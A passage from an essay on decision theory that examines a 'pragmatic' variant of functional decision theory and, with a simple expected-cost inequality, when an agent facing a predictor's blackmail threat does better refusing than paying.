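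The blackmailer's accuracy is the same in both rows. If FDT doesn't determine which row applies, we can't tell whether someone will refuse just from knowing that he follows it. Nor can the blackmailer, who would also need to know how he classifies forecasts like hers.

The Alignment Forum essay proposes a "pragmatic" version of FDT to get around this. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for anything that matches her decision process closely enough to be useful, including matches that require relabelling, as with the two calculators. She can test a possible match by comparing code, looking for inputs where the two processes diverge, or running randomised trials on someone who claims to predict her. She acts on a match only if doing so has a higher expected value than CDT's recommendation, given the chance that the match isn't real. Otherwise, she follows CDT.

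We can apply this to a threat that would cost H to suffer and D to buy off. Let *p* be the probability that the blackmailer's forecast really matches the target's decision process, and suppose that if it does, she is never wrong. If it doesn't, the letter comes whatever he would do. Refusing then costs (1 − *p*)H on average and paying costs D, so refusing is better when

*p* > 1 − D/H

Bob would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that Alice's forecast matches his decision process, and the target of Mechanical Blackmail more than 99.9 per cent sure. The target has only 24 hours to pay, which is hardly enough time to test the predictions of a blackmailer he has never met.

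According to the essay, agents will often find no match they can use, but this isn't a failure of the theory. The essay also says that a pragmatic FDT agent will fall back on CDT when others try to extort her by exploiting how she reasons about predictions. This could help against a driver who charges a fortune because she knows a hitchhiker will keep his word, but not against the blackmailer, because a CDT agent who gets her letter pays. The blackmailer therefore has good reason to keep her targets from learning how she makes her forecasts.
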